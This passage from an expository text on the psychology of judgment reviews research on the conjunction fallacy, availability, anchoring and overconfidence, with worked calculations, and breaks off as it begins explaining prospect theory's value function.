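Linda resembles a feminist but not a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller." When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rank the statements by resemblance instead of probability, the two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.98. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. They also showed 58 students two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and one that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. About two thirds found the argument from resemblance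 more convincing.

Experts made the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank her possible symptoms by likelihood. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, but partial paralysis is not. Across five cases, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical one alone.

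But resemblance to a type of person can't be the only cause of the fallacy. In another problem, a researcher randomly picks Mr F. from a health survey of a representative sample of men in British Columbia, and nothing is said about his personality. Of 115 undergraduates, 58 per cent thought it more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the errors to the link between age and heart attacks. When they asked instead about Mr F. having had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., being over 55, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. They concluded that a plausible cause can make a scenario seem more probable, as resemblance can.

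### Did people misunderstand the question?

Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that participants may not have committed a fallacy, because they understood words such as "probability" and "and" differently from the experimenters. In *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, the psychologist Katya Tentori reviews the attempts to test this objection.

People who read "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" might take the shorter statement to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed it to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, which reduced the error rate to 57 per cent. But the new wording also raised people's ratings of the statement merely by mentioning feminism. A cleaner method is to add a third option, that Linda is a bank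 teller and not a feminist, so that people have no reason to read the shorter statement as ruling out feminism. Tentori reports that the fallacy became less common with this option but remained prevalent.

The word "probable" may also cause the error, since in ordinary speech it can mean plausible or believable. A bet can be offered without using the word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Students chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared anywhere in the 20 rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start.

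The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does and can also appear without it. Its chance on any five rolls in a row is 2/3 × (1/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.8 per cent, and the extra green roll makes the longer sequence's chance a third lower. But the longer sequence looks more like the output of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose it, as did 62 per cent of those who only imagined playing.

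The dice problem didn't contain the words "probable" or "and", so misreading them can hardly explain why people chose the longer sequence. Interviews suggested that few had noticed that it contained the shorter one. When Tversky and Kahneman gave a new group two written arguments, one pointing this out and one based on resemblance, 76 per cent picked the correct argument. The results are good evidence that the error isn't merely verbal, but they also suggest that many people would abandon it once they saw that one sequence contained the other.

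Participants may also misread "and", which does not always mean that both things are true of the same person. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" has invited everyone in either group. To rule out this reading, Nicolao Bonini and colleagues ran an experiment in 2004 in which participants bet real money and were told that both events had to happen for them to win. The fallacy was still common. Tentori concludes that misreadings inflated the original rates, but that a well-chosen scenario with careful wording can still produce errors in more than half of judgments.

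### Counting women like Linda

Changing percentages to counts reduces the fallacy much more than rewording does. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. The rate dropped to 25 per cent when the questions asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

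Gigerenzer later used results like these to argue that the fallacy disappears when people think in frequencies, as he had argued for problems that call for Bayes's rule. Kahneman and Tversky remarked in 1996 that he seemed to have appropriated their finding. They also reported that the effect returned even with counts when separate groups estimated the two numbers.

Hertwig and Kahneman then tried to settle the matter in an adversarial collaboration published in 2001. They designed the experiments together, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers served as arbiter. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or "bank tellers and feminists", or "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected the third wording to remove the effect, because it can't refer to two separate groups of women. Participants answered similar questions about James, a college dropout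 from a Bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. The unlikely description of James was "Republicans" and the likely one was "artists".

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people online. The table shows the average estimates, out of 100, in all four experiments.

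| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and feminists" | "and are feminists" | Republicans | "and artists" | "and are artists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| 2001, second | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| 2001, third | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| 2021 replication | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

In the second 2001 experiment, Hertwig's wording removed the effect for both Linda and James. Unlike the other two experiments, it left out the filler questions, which Hertwig thought pushed people into comparing answers. The replication left them out too, and people still estimated about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, whichever way the question joined "feminist" and "bank teller". This is strong evidence against the idea that "and" causes the Linda effect.

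The James effect did not replicate, since people estimated slightly fewer Republican artists than Republicans. Perhaps the combination of Republican and artist seemed too odd. Tversky and Kahneman had found far fewer errors when the two parts of a statement clashed, as in "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby".

The most likely reason counts help in the health survey but not with Linda is that students in the survey answered both questions, so they could see that one group of men was part of the other. People who answer only one question have nothing to compare. If this is right, counting makes the overlap easier to notice but doesn't change the impression that leads to the error.

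### Payment, discussion and thinking aloud

People might also get the Linda problem wrong because they have no reason to think hard about it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-option version to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some worked alone, and others could discuss it in pairs or threes before answering individually. Half the conditions offered $4 for the right answer, and the others paid a flat $2.

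| Students who chose "feminist bank teller" | Flat payment | Paid for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. The drop in errors with payment is large, but effort may not explain all of it. Students who could earn the $4 also learned that there was a correct answer, which the others were not told. One of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, after accepting the conjunction rule, explained the mistake by saying, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Payment also did not help the dice players, who generally had not noticed the overlap.

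Discussion seems to work mainly by spreading the right answer from someone who already has it. If one member who could solve the problem alone were always enough to convince the group, paid groups of three would err only when all three members would have erred alone, which is 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 4 per cent of the time. They erred 10 per cent of the time, so some people who would have answered correctly alone apparently failed to persuade the others or were talked out of the right answer.

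Small changes in the description of Linda affect the error rate about as much as paying participants does. When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single", the error rate among unpaid students working alone fell from 58 to 36 per cent.

Rates of the error also vary for no obvious reason. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) had psychology students rate the statements about Linda from 0 to 100. In three studies at the same university, 37, 45 and 67 per cent made the error. The second study also asked for ratings before giving any description, and only 19 per cent made the error then.

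Marshall and Meins also asked the students to think aloud, hoping to slow them down. The average number of errors on three descriptions of people fell from 2.1 to 1.8. This only weakly supports the idea that haste causes the errors, because the students always thought aloud after working silently, and on different descriptions.

Thinking aloud made no clear difference to students' answers about a game with poker chips. A single player wins by drawing the right colour from a bag in which a quarter of the chips are that colour. On the opposing team, one player has an identical bag and the other has a bag in which three quarters of the chips are the right colour, and both must draw that colour to win. The team's chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the single player. In the three studies, between 55 and 72 per cent of the students rated the team more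 likely to win, an error that stereotypes can't explain. The students did better when both team members had poor bags, which suggests that the one good bag had raised their estimate of the team's chance.

Children did no better than chance at a version of this game with teddy bears and bricks, at any age from 4 to 11. When the problems described people, the error became more common with age. In the second study, 4- and 5-year-olds made it about half the time after hearing a story about a child, and 10- and 11-year-olds made it between 76 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the story. Marshall and Meins suggest that children have to learn which traits go together before resemblance can mislead them, whereas a simple failure to reason ought to become rarer with age.

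### Guesses that are informative

The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) offer a more charitable explanation in *Good Guesses*, starting from how people guess. Suppose Latif has offers from four law schools, and past students with the same choice went to Yale 38 per cent of the time, Harvard 30, Stanford 20 and NYU 12. "Yale" is a natural guess, although it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is natural too. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a very odd guess, even though it is more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70 per cent against 68).

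Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people want a guess to be informative as well as true. They score a guess by the following formula:

$$\text{expected value of a guess}=P\times J^{Q}$$

*P* is the probability that the guess is true, and a false guess is worth nothing. *Q* is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, so "Yale" has a *Q* of 3/4 and "Yale or Harvard" a *Q* of 1/2. *J* is how much the guesser values information. It is at least 1, and when it equals 1, only truth matters.

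Linda may or may not be a feminist and may or may not be a bank teller, which gives four possibilities. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. Suppose the probability that she is a bank teller is 0.10, and that 80 per cent of women like her are feminists whatever their job. The probability that she is a feminist bank teller is then 0.08. "Feminist bank teller" is the better guess if

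$$0.08\times J^{3/4}>0.10\times J^{1/2}$$

Dividing both sides by 0.08 × *J*<sup>1/2</sup> gives *J*<sup>1/4</sup> > 1.25, so *J* must exceed 1.25<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.44. At *J* = 2, "bank teller" scores higher, 0.141 to 0.135. At *J* = 5, "feminist bank teller" scores higher, 0.267 to 0.224. The threshold of 2.44 requires only a modest preference for information, since "Yale" is the best guess about Latif only if *J* is above 10.25. Linda is probably not a bank teller, so neither statement about her is a good guess, but one is better than the other.

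On this account, people who choose "feminist bank teller" are rating the statements by how good they are as guesses rather than by how probable they are. Dorst and Mandelkern think that, depending on the wording of the question, this is often no mistake. When it is one, they think it is understandable, because people weigh guesses whenever they think or talk about something uncertain.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered a similar idea in 1983 and doubted it. They thought it unlikely that anyone would take a request to rank statements by probability as a request to rank them by usefulness. Dorst and Mandelkern reasonably reply that people judge guesses so often that they may do it by default.

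Tversky and Kahneman's other objection, that the fallacy also appears in numerical estimates and in bets, is harder to answer. When people estimate what percentage of men have had a heart attack, 10 per cent is no more informative an answer than 20. A preference for informative answers therefore gives them no reason to name a higher percentage for men who have had a heart attack and are also over 55, yet 65 per cent of students did. Dorst and Mandelkern predict that errors will shrink when people estimate frequencies. Errors do shrink when people estimate counts, but the 2021 replication still found that estimates nearly doubled. People who bet money on the longer dice sequence also gain nothing by being informative.

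### Evidence mistaken for probability

Tentori instead attributes the error to people responding to how strongly the evidence supports the added claim, when they should judge how probable the whole statement is. Evidence supports a claim if it raises the claim's probability, and a claim can be very probable without any support from the evidence at hand.

In 2013, Tentori and colleagues separated how probable an added detail is from how strongly the evidence supports it. They told participants that O. has a degree in violin performance, then asked whether O. was most likely to be an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Participants thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everyone owns one, but the degree is evidence only for the lessons. Of the people who committed the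 fallacy, 83 per cent chose the option with music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79 per cent of those who committed it chose "can ski" over "has a driving licence".

Both results count against Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, which favours the more likely addition when two statements rule out the same number of possibilities. They suspect that owning an umbrella has too little to do with any sensible question about O. to count as informative. This explanation may be right for umbrellas but seems less convincing for driving licences.

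Tentori's account also fits one result poorly. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a 1986 study in which Frank Yates and Bruce Carlson asked people about two unrelated predictions, that Michigan's governor would raise the state income tax and that the actress Bo Derek would win an Academy Award. People committed the fallacy 56 per cent of the time, although neither event is evidence for the other. Dorst and Mandelkern allow that the fallacy may have several causes, which seems likely given these results.

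Measuring support also makes representativeness less vague. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2001 that evidence is representative of a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This is one of the standard measures of support, so Tentori treats her account as a more precise version of Tversky and Kahneman's. She also agrees with them that the answer is a real error, and thinks people are better at judging support than probability. In one of her studies, students judged how much a fellow student's sex bore on facts such as whether that student had a driving licence. These judgments were more accurate, and changed less over about a week, than their judgments of how probable the facts were.

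Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, treat a guess as a compressed message. The speaker has probabilities for all the possible answers but says only a few words, and the listener has to reconstruct the probabilities from those words. A good guess lets the listener arrive at probabilities close to the speaker's.

In Quillien and colleagues' worked example, the speaker thinks that Linda is a feminist with probability 0.6 and a bank teller with probability 0.05, independently of each other. The listener assumes that any possibility the speaker mentions is twice as likely as one the speaker leaves out. "Bank teller" covers two of the four possibilities, so the listener gives each of those 1/3 and the others 1/6. That makes Linda a feminist with probability 1/2 and a bank teller with probability 2/3. "Feminist bank teller" covers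 one possibility, which gets 2/5, and the others get 1/5 each. Linda is then a feminist with probability 3/5, which matches the speaker's belief, and a bank teller with probability 3/5, which is still far too high but a little closer than 2/3. On their measure of mismatch, where zero is a perfect match, "feminist bank teller" scores 0.72 and "bank teller" 0.89.

They tested their theory in four experiments on other kinds of guess, and it predicted well which guesses people make and prefer. For Linda they offer only this calculation, and they say the fallacy probably has other causes too. They are also less forgiving than Dorst and Mandelkern. In their view, the answer comes from a well-designed habit of summarising beliefs, but people are applying it to a question that calls for something else. They think anyone who stakes more money on "feminist bank teller" than on "bank teller" has made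 a mistake that could lose them money.

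## Availability, anchoring and overconfidence

The conjunction fallacy also occurs when people estimate how common words are. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Later in the same questionnaire, they asked how many would end in "-ing". Every word ending in "-ing" has "n" in that position, so the second number can't be larger than the first. But as Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1996, the median estimate for the "-ing" words was nearly three times as high. They thought people had judged by how easily examples came to mind, a heuristic called availability.

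### Judging by what comes to mind

Someone who uses availability might estimate a town's divorce rate by recalling divorces among their friends. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that this is usually sensible, because people recall common things more easily than rare ones. But things are also easier to recall if they are famous, vivid or recently seen. A driver who has just passed an overturned car will think accidents more likely for a while, although the roads are no more dangerous than before.

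In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and twenty to less famous people of the other, such as William Fulbright. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down as many names as they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others.

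In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Their median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask".

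Availability can also mislead people about things they have to imagine. A group of ten people can form 45 different committees of two and also 45 of eight, since choosing two members is the same as choosing eight people to leave out. But people's median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Small committees are easier to picture, because ten people can split into five separate pairs but can't form even two separate groups of eight.

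People also see connections that aren't there, an error called illusory correlation. Loren and Jean Chapman showed people drawings supposedly made by mental patients, each with a diagnosis, and later asked how often particular features and diagnoses had gone together. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the two went together less often than they would by chance. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the idea of suspicion makes people think of eyes, and that people mistake the strength of this association for a memory of having seen the two together.

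Tversky and Kahneman read out pairs of words, some related, such as "knife" and "fork", and others unrelated, such as "head" and "fork". Listeners thought they had heard the related pairs more often, although both kinds had come up equally often. A separate group heard the same pairs, then received a written list of the first words and tried to supply the second ones. They did much better on the related pairs.

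An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman partly answers Gigerenzer's complaint that nobody can say in advance when people will use representativeness. They showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and asked about paths that run from top to bottom through one symbol in each row. Fifty-four people thought that more paths had six X's than had five X's and one O, but 33 per cent of paths have six X's and 40 per cent have five. Since most symbols are X's, a path of only X's is easier to trace.

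Tversky and Kahneman then gave 82 other people the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw a card from a pack that is five-sixths X's. Because there were no paths to trace, they expected people to judge by resemblance and favour five X's and one O, which matches the pack. This time 71 people did so, and they were right. Tversky and Kahneman had therefore predicted which heuristic people would use and when it would help, though only for one pair of problems.

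### Did people judge the letters by availability?

According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, the 2016 Many Labs 3 project replicated the original letter result with about 2,900 people, who also thought the letters were more common in first place in a word than in third.

The availability explanation is less secure. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, and Tversky and Kahneman chose five of the eight exceptions. They needed exceptions because judging by availability gives the right answer for a typical consonant. But someone who thought of no examples, and knew only that most consonants are more common in first place, would also get all five letters wrong.

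Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, measured availability directly, comparing the first and second letter positions in German words. Some students had ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in each position, and others tried to think of a single word as fast as possible. For all 13 letters, words with the letter in first position were at least as easy to produce on both measures. If people judged by availability, they should have rated every letter as more common in first position.

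Sedlmeier and colleagues asked students how often letters come first or second in German words. The students' estimates mostly rose and fell with the true proportions, though they overestimated low ones and underestimated high ones. They knew, for example, that C comes second far more often than first. Sedlmeier and colleagues concluded that people keep a rough count of letters as they read. Their study used a different language and a different letter position from Tversky and Kahneman's, so it doesn't show how the American participants in that earlier study reached their answers. But Tversky and Kahneman never measured how easily people could think of words with each letter, so their results don't show it either.

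There is a similar dispute about causes of death. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate how common dramatic causes are, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Pachur disagrees in *The perception of dramatic risks*, arguing that the media are biased but people's minds are not.

### Ease of recall or amount recalled?

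Listeners found the famous names easier to remember and also remembered more of them. They may have judged by that ease, or simply by the names they could remember. The second possibility would make availability rather trivial, since everyone has to judge from what comes to mind.

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness out of 10. Six examples are easy to find, but twelve are hard. The women who described twelve rated themselves lower, at 5.2 against 6.3, even though they had recalled more evidence of being assertive. Other women described occasions when they had been unassertive, and they showed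 the reverse pattern, rating their assertiveness at 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The women seem to have taken their difficulty in finding examples as a sign that such behaviour was untypical of them. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, and that result was significant.

Hundreds of studies followed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 of them and found a medium-sized effect, up to a third smaller after allowing for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor positive results). How easy people said the task had felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

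Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that even this is far too generous. A small study can usually reach statistical significance only if chance has exaggerated its result. So if journals publish mainly significant results, published small studies will show larger effects than big ones, and analysts can use the trend to estimate what an extremely large study would find. In Weingarten and Hutchinson's data, seven samples of fewer than ten people distorted the trend. When the analysis gave larger studies more weight, the estimated effect was practically zero. Of 128 published tests, 83 per cent were significant, but the analysis suggested that only about 8 per cent would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

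Large replications support this. A 2019 study repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,323 people from a nationally representative American sample and found no effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer also found none with 661 people. Ease might still matter when people have no settled opinion, such as on how expensive a shop is, where one set of three studies found strong effects. But on current evidence, people judge by what they recall, and there is little reason to think ease also affects their judgments.

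### Numbers that pull an estimate

People's estimates also move towards a number they have just considered, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. When the wheel gave 10, the median estimate was 25 per cent, and when it gave 65, the median was 45. Participants had seen the wheel spin, so they had little reason to think the number was a hint. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

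People can also create an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard:

$$8\times7\times6\times5\times4\times3\times2\times1$$

Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds a student can do only the first few multiplications and then has to guess the rest. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in descending order but only 6 in ascending order. Tversky and Kahneman first published this experiment in their 1973 article on availability, and a year later they used it to illustrate anchoring. Their use of the same experiment for two different heuristics gives some support to Gigerenzer's complaint that the heuristics were too vague.

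Anchoring may also explain why people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets, one of which paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew seven reds in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is only 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48 per cent. They apparently started from 90 per cent and did not adjust down far enough. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought these errors could make people too optimistic about plans, which need every step to succeed, and too relaxed about nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part fails.

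### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. Someone who has just considered 65 per cent decides that it is too high, moves down and stops too soon, perhaps at the first number that seems plausible. Someone who starts at 10 moves up and also stops too soon. Some theorists think that stopping early is a reasonable way to save effort. But if stopping early were the whole explanation, people should adjust further when they are paid for accuracy, and in the wheel experiment they did not. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that looked for signs of adjustment in experiments of this kind and found none. Adjustment is more plausible when people choose their own starting point, as when someone works out the year George Washington became president by starting from 1776.

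Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether the figure is above or below 65 per cent, a person considers whether it could be 65 per cent, and so thinks of facts that would fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate, and they push it up. Considering 10 per cent brings different facts to mind, such as how many countries there are elsewhere. This explains why the effect can persist when people are paid to be accurate, because thinking harder about a biased set of facts doesn't remove the bias. But anchors also affect estimates of proportions that people can see in front of them. *Perceptual anchoring effects* points out that selective recall has trouble explaining this, because these estimates don't require people to remember any examples.

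Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that an anchor changes people's sense of the scale rather than their beliefs about what they are judging. Suppose a man estimates a raccoon's weight in pounds and then a giraffe's. Next to his small number for the raccoon, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so he gives a lower number for the giraffe than he otherwise would, though he imagines the same giraffe. If he first rates the raccoon's weight on a seven-point scale instead, the rating does not change his estimate for the giraffe. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* explains that selective recall predicts a change, because he has thought about a light animal either way.

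The difference affects whether anchoring leads people to act unwisely. If the anchor has changed only how a man uses the scale of pounds, he still knows roughly how big a giraffe is and can act on that knowledge. If it has changed which facts he has in mind, his decisions may change too. Many researchers now think several processes are at work, which seems likely because no single explanation fits the wheel, multiplication and giraffe experiments equally well.

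### Hints, random numbers and prices

Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology when people could take the anchor as a hint. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) tested it on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than in the original study. But the anchors were true statements, such as that Mount Everest is shorter than 45,500 feet. Someone who doesn't know the height can reasonably assume that the experimenter had a reason to mention that number. The results are therefore weak evidence about anchors that are obviously random.

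Random anchors can shift factual estimates, but it is doubtful that they have much effect on what people will pay for something. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy items such as wine and chocolates for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students whose digits were above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and found very weak effects, and with lottery tickets they found none.

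### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists used "overconfidence" for different errors until Don Moore and Paul Healy separated them in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who scores 12 out of 20 thinks she scored 15. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't, as when she thinks she beat most of the class but was average. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, as when she is certain that her score is between 14 and 16.

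People's errors about their own performance and about how they compare with others often go in opposite directions. Suppose everyone expects to score 6 on a ten-question quiz, but it is very hard and they all score 3. A student can tell that it went badly but not exactly how badly, so she guesses that she scored 4. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, at 5. She has overestimated her score but placed herself below average. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score but thinks she beat them. Moore and Healy found this pattern, which can arise even when people reason sensibly from limited information.

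Overprecision is the most consistent of the three forms of overconfidence. In several studies, researchers asked people for a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value should fall outside such ranges 2 per cent of the time, but Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies it fell outside about 30 per cent of the time. Experts made the same mistake, and rewarding people for well-judged ranges did not eliminate it.

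Tversky and Kahneman thought people were anchoring on their best guess and not moving far enough from it either way. To test this, they had one group name a value for each of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that had a 10 per cent chance, in the group's view, of being too low, or of being too high. A second group saw typical answers from the first and gave odds that the truth lay on the expected side. If both groups had the same beliefs, the odds should have been 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, because events it gave a 10 per cent chance happened 24 per cent of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time.

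Later work confirms that the form of the question matters a lot. Dorst and Mandelkern describe a study in which people's 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 39 per cent of the time when they named a whole range, and 57 per cent when they named each end separately. In another study, people gave ten ranges that they were meant to be 90 per cent sure of, then guessed that only six were right. Ranges also hardly widen when researchers ask for 99 per cent confidence instead of 75. Many people evidently do not set their ranges to match the percentage. Dorst and Mandelkern think these people are offering an informative guess, the same explanation they gave for answers about Linda. That would make overprecision partly a misunderstanding of the question, but it is still a problem for an engineer who takes an expert's 98 per cent range literally.

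### Hard quizzes and unrepresentative ones

Researchers also measure confidence with quizzes in which people choose between two answers to each question and say how likely they are to be right. When they say 90 per cent, they may be right only about 75 per cent of the time. On very easy quizzes this overconfidence disappears or turns into underconfidence. Some of this shift is almost automatic. A person who can't tell hard questions from easy ones, and so is 75 per cent confident in every answer, will look overconfident on a quiz where they get 60 per cent right and underconfident on one where they get 90 per cent right.

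Gigerenzer attributed overconfidence to the way quiz questions are chosen. Suppose a German is asked which of two cities is larger and chooses the one with a team in the top football league. If this clue is right for 90 per cent of all pairs of German cities, she is entitled to be 90 per cent confident. But people who write quizzes like surprising questions, and may pick many pairs for which the clue fails. She will then get fewer than 90 per cent right, although her confidence was reasonable. The objection resembles the one about K, L, N, R and V. If it is correct, overconfidence should disappear when researchers pick the questions at random.

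Overconfidence did disappear in some experiments with randomly chosen pairs, including Gigerenzer's own. Kahneman and Tversky replied that those questions were fairly easy, and that other researchers who chose slightly harder pairs at random still found substantial overconfidence. People are also overconfident when they forecast recessions or diagnose patients, where nobody has picked the cases to be tricky. So tricky questions can exaggerate overconfidence, but they don't account for all of it.

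Gigerenzer's other evidence came from asking people how many questions they had answered correctly. In a study by Ruth May, psychology students got 72 per cent right. Their average confidence in single answers was 81 per cent, but their average estimate of their total score was 63 per cent. These beliefs contradict each other, because someone who is 81 per cent sure of each answer on a 100-question test should expect to get 81 right, not 63.

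Kahneman and Tversky explained the gap by saying that people judge a single answer by weighing the arguments for and against it, but judge their total by considering how hard the test was and how they usually do. For the same reason, professors who know that they always finish projects late still expect to finish the current one on time. Gigerenzer largely agreed that people make the two judgements differently, but he objected to calling confidence in a single answer an error, because on one view of probability only repeated events have probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky replied that most experimenters had told participants to match their confidence to how often they expected to be right. They also gave the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that she is 99 per cent sure of a full recovery, when only 75 per cent of the patients she tells this recover fully. The patient has good reason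 to complain, whether or not a single operation can have a probability.

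## Prospect theory: how people choose between gambles

People can know the exact probability of every outcome and still choose in ways that expected utility theory rules out. Allais's pair of gambles shows this. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes. The prizes were imaginary and in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family lived on about 3,000 pounds a month.

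| Choice | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| First | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Second | C: 33% chance of 2,500, 67% chance of nothing | 83% |
| Second | D: 34% chance of 2,400, 66% chance of nothing | 17% |

Most people chose B and then C, and no one who maximises expected utility can do that. Let *u* be a person's utility for money, with *u*(0) = 0. Choosing B over A means

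$$u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)+0.66\,u(2400)$$

and subtracting 0.66 *u*(2400) from both sides leaves

$$0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)$$

Choosing C over D means exactly the reverse:

$$0.33\,u(2500)>0.34\,u(2400)$$

The contradiction holds for every possible *u*, however cautious the person is. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so choosing B and then C violates independence.

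The problem also arises when probabilities aren't stated and participants are financial professionals. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers about bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. Given a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more, 68 per cent took the sure money. When both options instead paid nothing for a rise of less than 30 points, 77 per cent preferred the bet. Just over half made both choices and so violated independence.

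A defender of rational choice could give up only the independence axiom, but Kahneman and Tversky thought that people also depart from the standard picture in more basic ways.

### Gains and losses instead of wealth

In a study published in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84 per cent took the certain 500. They asked 68 others to imagine receiving 2,000 pounds and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69 per cent chose the gamble.

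In both problems, the safe option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Someone who cares only about how much money they end up with would choose the same way both times. People apparently took the initial gift for granted and looked only at what would change afterwards. Prospect theory therefore assigns value to gains and losses rather than to total wealth. It measures them from a reference point, usually what a person has now.

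The theory's value function gives the worth of each gain or loss. In the 1992 version it is

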